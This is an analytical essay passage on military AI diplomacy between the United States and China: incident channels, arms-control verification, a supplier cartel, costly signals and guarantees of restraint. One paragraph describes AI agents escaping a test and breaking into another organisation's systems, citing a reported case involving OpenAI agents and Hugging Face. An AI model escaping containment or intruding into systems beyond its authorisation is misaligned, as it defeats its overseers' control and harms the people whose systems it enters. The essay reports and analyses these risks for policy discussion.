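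Support has also weakened at a separate series of international summits. In The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both backed a call for responsible military AI. China declined to sign the next document, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, and the United States and China did not.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan, a retired American general, welcomes this non-binding statement but thinks it covers the easiest part of the problem. AI could still shape a president's decision through many other systems. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command and communications, which receive information from ordinary sensors and intelligence networks. For example, an analyst might use a language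 model to summarise reports, and a mistake in the summary could reach the president without anyone mentioning that AI was involved.

The statement gives a trailing state even less protection from deliberate attack. Both governments promised to keep humans in charge of their own nuclear weapons, but neither ruled out using AI to find the other's missiles or disrupt its command system.

### The US–China dialogue

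The United States and China have since resumed talks, holding a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the talks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected the next meeting by November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* contrasts the American term for the talks, "super intelligence", with the Chinese foreign ministry's plainer "China-US AI Dialogue".

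The AI incident channel that the US and China plan could keep an accident from becoming a war. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Beijing might think the American government had ordered the attack. A quick call with technical details could help correct the mistake. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, points out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on.

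This kind of channel is much less useful against a leading state that attacks on purpose. That state could even use it to claim that the attack was an accident. The trailing state would need independent evidence to check the claim, and a government with weaker AI may be slower to find that evidence.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi said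 the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

Neither the US nor China has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would have to decide which operations are "major" and how much a human must do. An officer who approved 1,000 targets in an hour would spend an average of 3.6 seconds on each, but might still satisfy a loose version of the rule.

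The understanding also does not limit the competition itself. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Straits Times, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the near future. Chris McGuire, a former American official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. VOA reports that he thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

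### Why arms control is harder for AI

Even two governments that wanted a treaty would struggle to verify compliance with it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, based on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how deeply it is built into the economy and the armed forces.

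Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that inspects nuclear sites, because AI inspections could reveal too much. Nuclear inspectors can measure the uranium at a power station while learning little about the country's military or economy. But the same AI model could be used in an office, a warehouse and a military headquarters. To find out what it did in each, inspectors might need to see its code, its training data and how the armed forces used it. A rival could use that information to attack the armed forces or copy the technology.

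Earlier treaties support the argument that agreements restrain states better when compliance can be checked. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles that inspectors could count, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned weapons that a state can develop in laboratories much like those that make vaccines. It did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years after signing it.

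Patell and Guest explain that an AI treaty would require the leader to convince its rival that the models the rival knew about couldn't or wouldn't be used against it, and that no secret models existed. The first is difficult to prove because anyone with a model's trained parameters can cheaply remove many of its restrictions, so an inspector who approved a model would also have to show that nobody had changed it afterward. Proving the second might require the rival to track a large share of the leader's computing power.

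Occasional inspections would probably be too slow. Suppose the leader has 200 large data centres and runs a forbidden project in one of them. Inspectors who visit 20 centres chosen at random each year have a 10 per cent chance of reaching the right one in the first year and about a 41 per cent chance over five years. They would also have to recognise the project, and the leader might move it before they arrived. Permanent monitoring of all 200 would be much faster but would expose far more of the leader's secrets.

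### A cartel of states and firms

Vaynman and Volpe would try to make military AI easier to recognise before limiting it. Their example is the long-range missile. In the 1960s, American and Soviet missiles stood on launch pads similar to those for space rockets. Both countries later moved their missiles into remote underground silos, while most space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. The governments did this to protect the missiles and lift heavier satellites, but it also allowed outsiders to tell the two apart.

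Without similar choices, AI will probably make weapons harder to recognise. A warship with no crew needs no cabins or lifeboats, so it could look like a cargo vessel. A company's engineers might turn its delivery drones into military scouts within hours if they only had to change the software.

The proposed remedy is a cartel of the leading AI states and companies. Its members would require military AI to carry a digital watermark, run on separate hardware or explain its decisions in a way people can check. They would audit each other's systems and sell advanced military AI only to countries that followed the same standards. Outsiders could face stricter rules than members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control exports of nuclear technology, similarly shut India out of much of that trade until 2008.

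Companies might join the cartel for commercial reasons. Owners of certified forests can charge more for their wood, and American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets might have cost them $600 million a year. Armed forces are large customers for AI, so a government could give companies a reason to join by refusing to buy from any that stay out.

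The effect of an agreement on a trailing state depends largely on whether it can join. China is an obvious candidate, and would learn more about what American armed forces were using. A smaller state would more likely stay outside. It might welcome a more predictable rivalry between the great powers, but the stricter rules could keep it permanently behind.

The cartel would give its members information but not safety, because a watermark that identifies a drone as military doesn't stop its owner from using it. Watermarks could even help the leading state by showing a rival exactly how far behind the rival was. The cartel would be most useful if its members then limited the weapons it had allowed them to count.

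The scheme also fits drones and missiles much better than cyber operations. The strongest known hacking tools are general models such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI sells to ordinary customers with safeguards. The leading state could mark the copy in its military headquarters and use an unmarked copy to break into a rival's network. The rival probably wouldn't know which copy had attacked it.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their cartel can work only if no state can gain a massive advantage by getting AGI first or keep a secret lead for long. Otherwise, cheating would be too tempting for anyone to risk an agreement. They expect the major powers to reach important milestones at about the same time. The cartel is therefore a way to manage competition between near-equals, and it offers little to a state whose rival is about to gain a decisive lead.

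### Can the leader make a promise believable?

If a treaty isn't possible, the leader could try to reassure its rivals on its own. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might convince other states that it would not threaten their survival, even if advanced AI let it do so easily. They look for costly signals, actions that make a promise believable because a state that didn't mean it would lose too much by taking them. They distinguish four kinds by when the leader bears the loss.

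| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge | Others may be unable to punish a dominant state |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI obey limits | An aggressive leader would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Yearly spending on the same research | An aggressive leader would pay too |
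| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | A deposit held by another country | The deposit may be too small |

A simple version of their model shows why sunk costs are such a poor signal of restraint. Suppose a war would cost each side 20, and the trailing state will attack unless the leader pays for a signal. A restrained leader gains nothing from dominating its rival, so it would pay at most 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader values domination at 100, so it would pay up to 120 to avoid the war and dominate later. The aggressive leader is therefore willing to pay more for the signal than the restrained one.

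Tying hands works differently, because the leader is penalized only if it breaks its promise. In this example, a penalty of 30 would still leave an aggressive leader with 70 from domination, so the penalty would have to reach 100 to stop it. Political embarrassment is unlikely to be that large a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and foreign governments could do little to a state that no longer needed them.

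A deposit seems more promising. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The United States could benefit from the chips without bringing them home, which it couldn't do with money. But an aggressive leading state might capture the chips while attacking its rival, or build enough new ones at home to do without them.

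All these signals face what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. The leader has to make its promise now, but the trailing state needs that promise to hold after AI has made the leader much stronger, which is the commitment problem again. A deposit equal to a tenth of the leader's economy today would equal only a hundredth of it if AI made that economy ten times larger.

The other difficulty, called the type shift problem, is that the leading state's intentions may change as well as its power. Elections bring in new people, and the same people may want more once they can get it. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later, under a different president. In 2018 a new American president abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, although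 inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the agreed limits. Both promises may have been sincere when the governments made them.

Patell and Guest argue that restraint is still worth trying because the trailing state doesn't need complete reassurance. Suppose it would lose 100 units of value if it were dominated and 20 if it went to war. It attacks if it thinks domination is more than 20 per cent likely. If it is certain that its rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, it holds back only if it thinks the chance of abuse is at most 20 per cent. If it thinks such an advantage is only 40 per cent likely, it holds back even if it thinks the chance of abuse is 50 per cent. Weak promises can therefore help prevent an attack while it is uncertain whether the technology will be decisive. If the trailing state expects the lead to be temporary, the promises also need to hold only until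 it catches up.

Several modest steps might together help restrain the United States. It could require its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, appoint officials with a record of restraint and give Congress more control over the use of force. Any new law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill would have covered combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week, but an AI-directed attack might take minutes and involve no soldiers in combat. Patell and Guest also warn that special rules for new AI weapons could frighten rivals by making them think the weapons are nearly ready.

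### Removing the option of attack

A leader could go further and try to make an attack impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI that could not design overwhelming weapons, or that refused to help with them. Nobody knows how to make such refusals reliable. An AI that helped with ordinary physics or biology might also produce discoveries that engineers could turn into weapons, and it might help build a successor without the same limits.

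The leading state could also build restrictions into its weapons. A missile could disable itself if it entered a rival's airspace, or an interceptor could fire only after an attack had begun. A geographical limit is simpler, because the missile only has to track its location. A system that has to detect who attacked first is much easier to fool. The owner might fake an attack to unlock its own weapons, or the enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. The trailing state would also have to know that the leader had no large stock of unrestricted weapons.

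The leading state could instead connect its military data centres to a switch that would cut their power if it struck first. The nuclear agreement with Iran is a loose precedent, since it provided for UN sanctions to return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But Iran was a weaker state under pressure from stronger ones. The switch would also give rivals a reason to fake an attack, because a false alarm could disable the leader's armed forces. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept anything like this today.

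### Does restraint concede too much?

Some American strategists want restraint for other reasons. In *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue that the United States should take on fewer military commitments and concentrate on the economic sources of AI power. They think its location and nuclear weapons already make the country secure, so a Chinese advance in AI would matter only if it endangered American territory. They would also rely less on punitive trade measures and more on partnerships that give the United States access to chips and minerals.

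China might find this more convincing than a pledge, because it can see whether American forces leave Asia, and sending them back takes time. But CSIS also favours heavy investment in AI, looser regulation and replacing soldiers with machines, all of which could increase the American lead. Mueller adds, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments trust actions more than words. A state that is racing to win in AI will have trouble looking harmless, even if it brings some of its troops home. American allies that lost protection when those troops left might also feel less secure.

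Critics could object that any such policy gives rivals too much. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would be acting in its own interest, giving up the ability to destroy a rival's independence in exchange for a lower risk of a terrible war. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for victory.

This is a good answer if the concession is that narrow, but some of the proposed measures go further. Missiles that can't enter Chinese airspace couldn't strike Chinese bases during an invasion of Taiwan, even though a strike on those bases would not threaten China's survival. Patell and Guest also recognise that a rival might use its fear of American AI to press for less reasonable promises. A one-sided promise would become more dangerous if China caught up.

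How much the leader should concede therefore depends on how likely a preventive attack is. Burdette and Demelash consider preventive war over AGI unlikely, and if they are right, the leader gains little from guarantees that require major concessions. Guarantees that require smaller concessions are easier to justify, but an aggressive leader could also fake or abandon them more easily.
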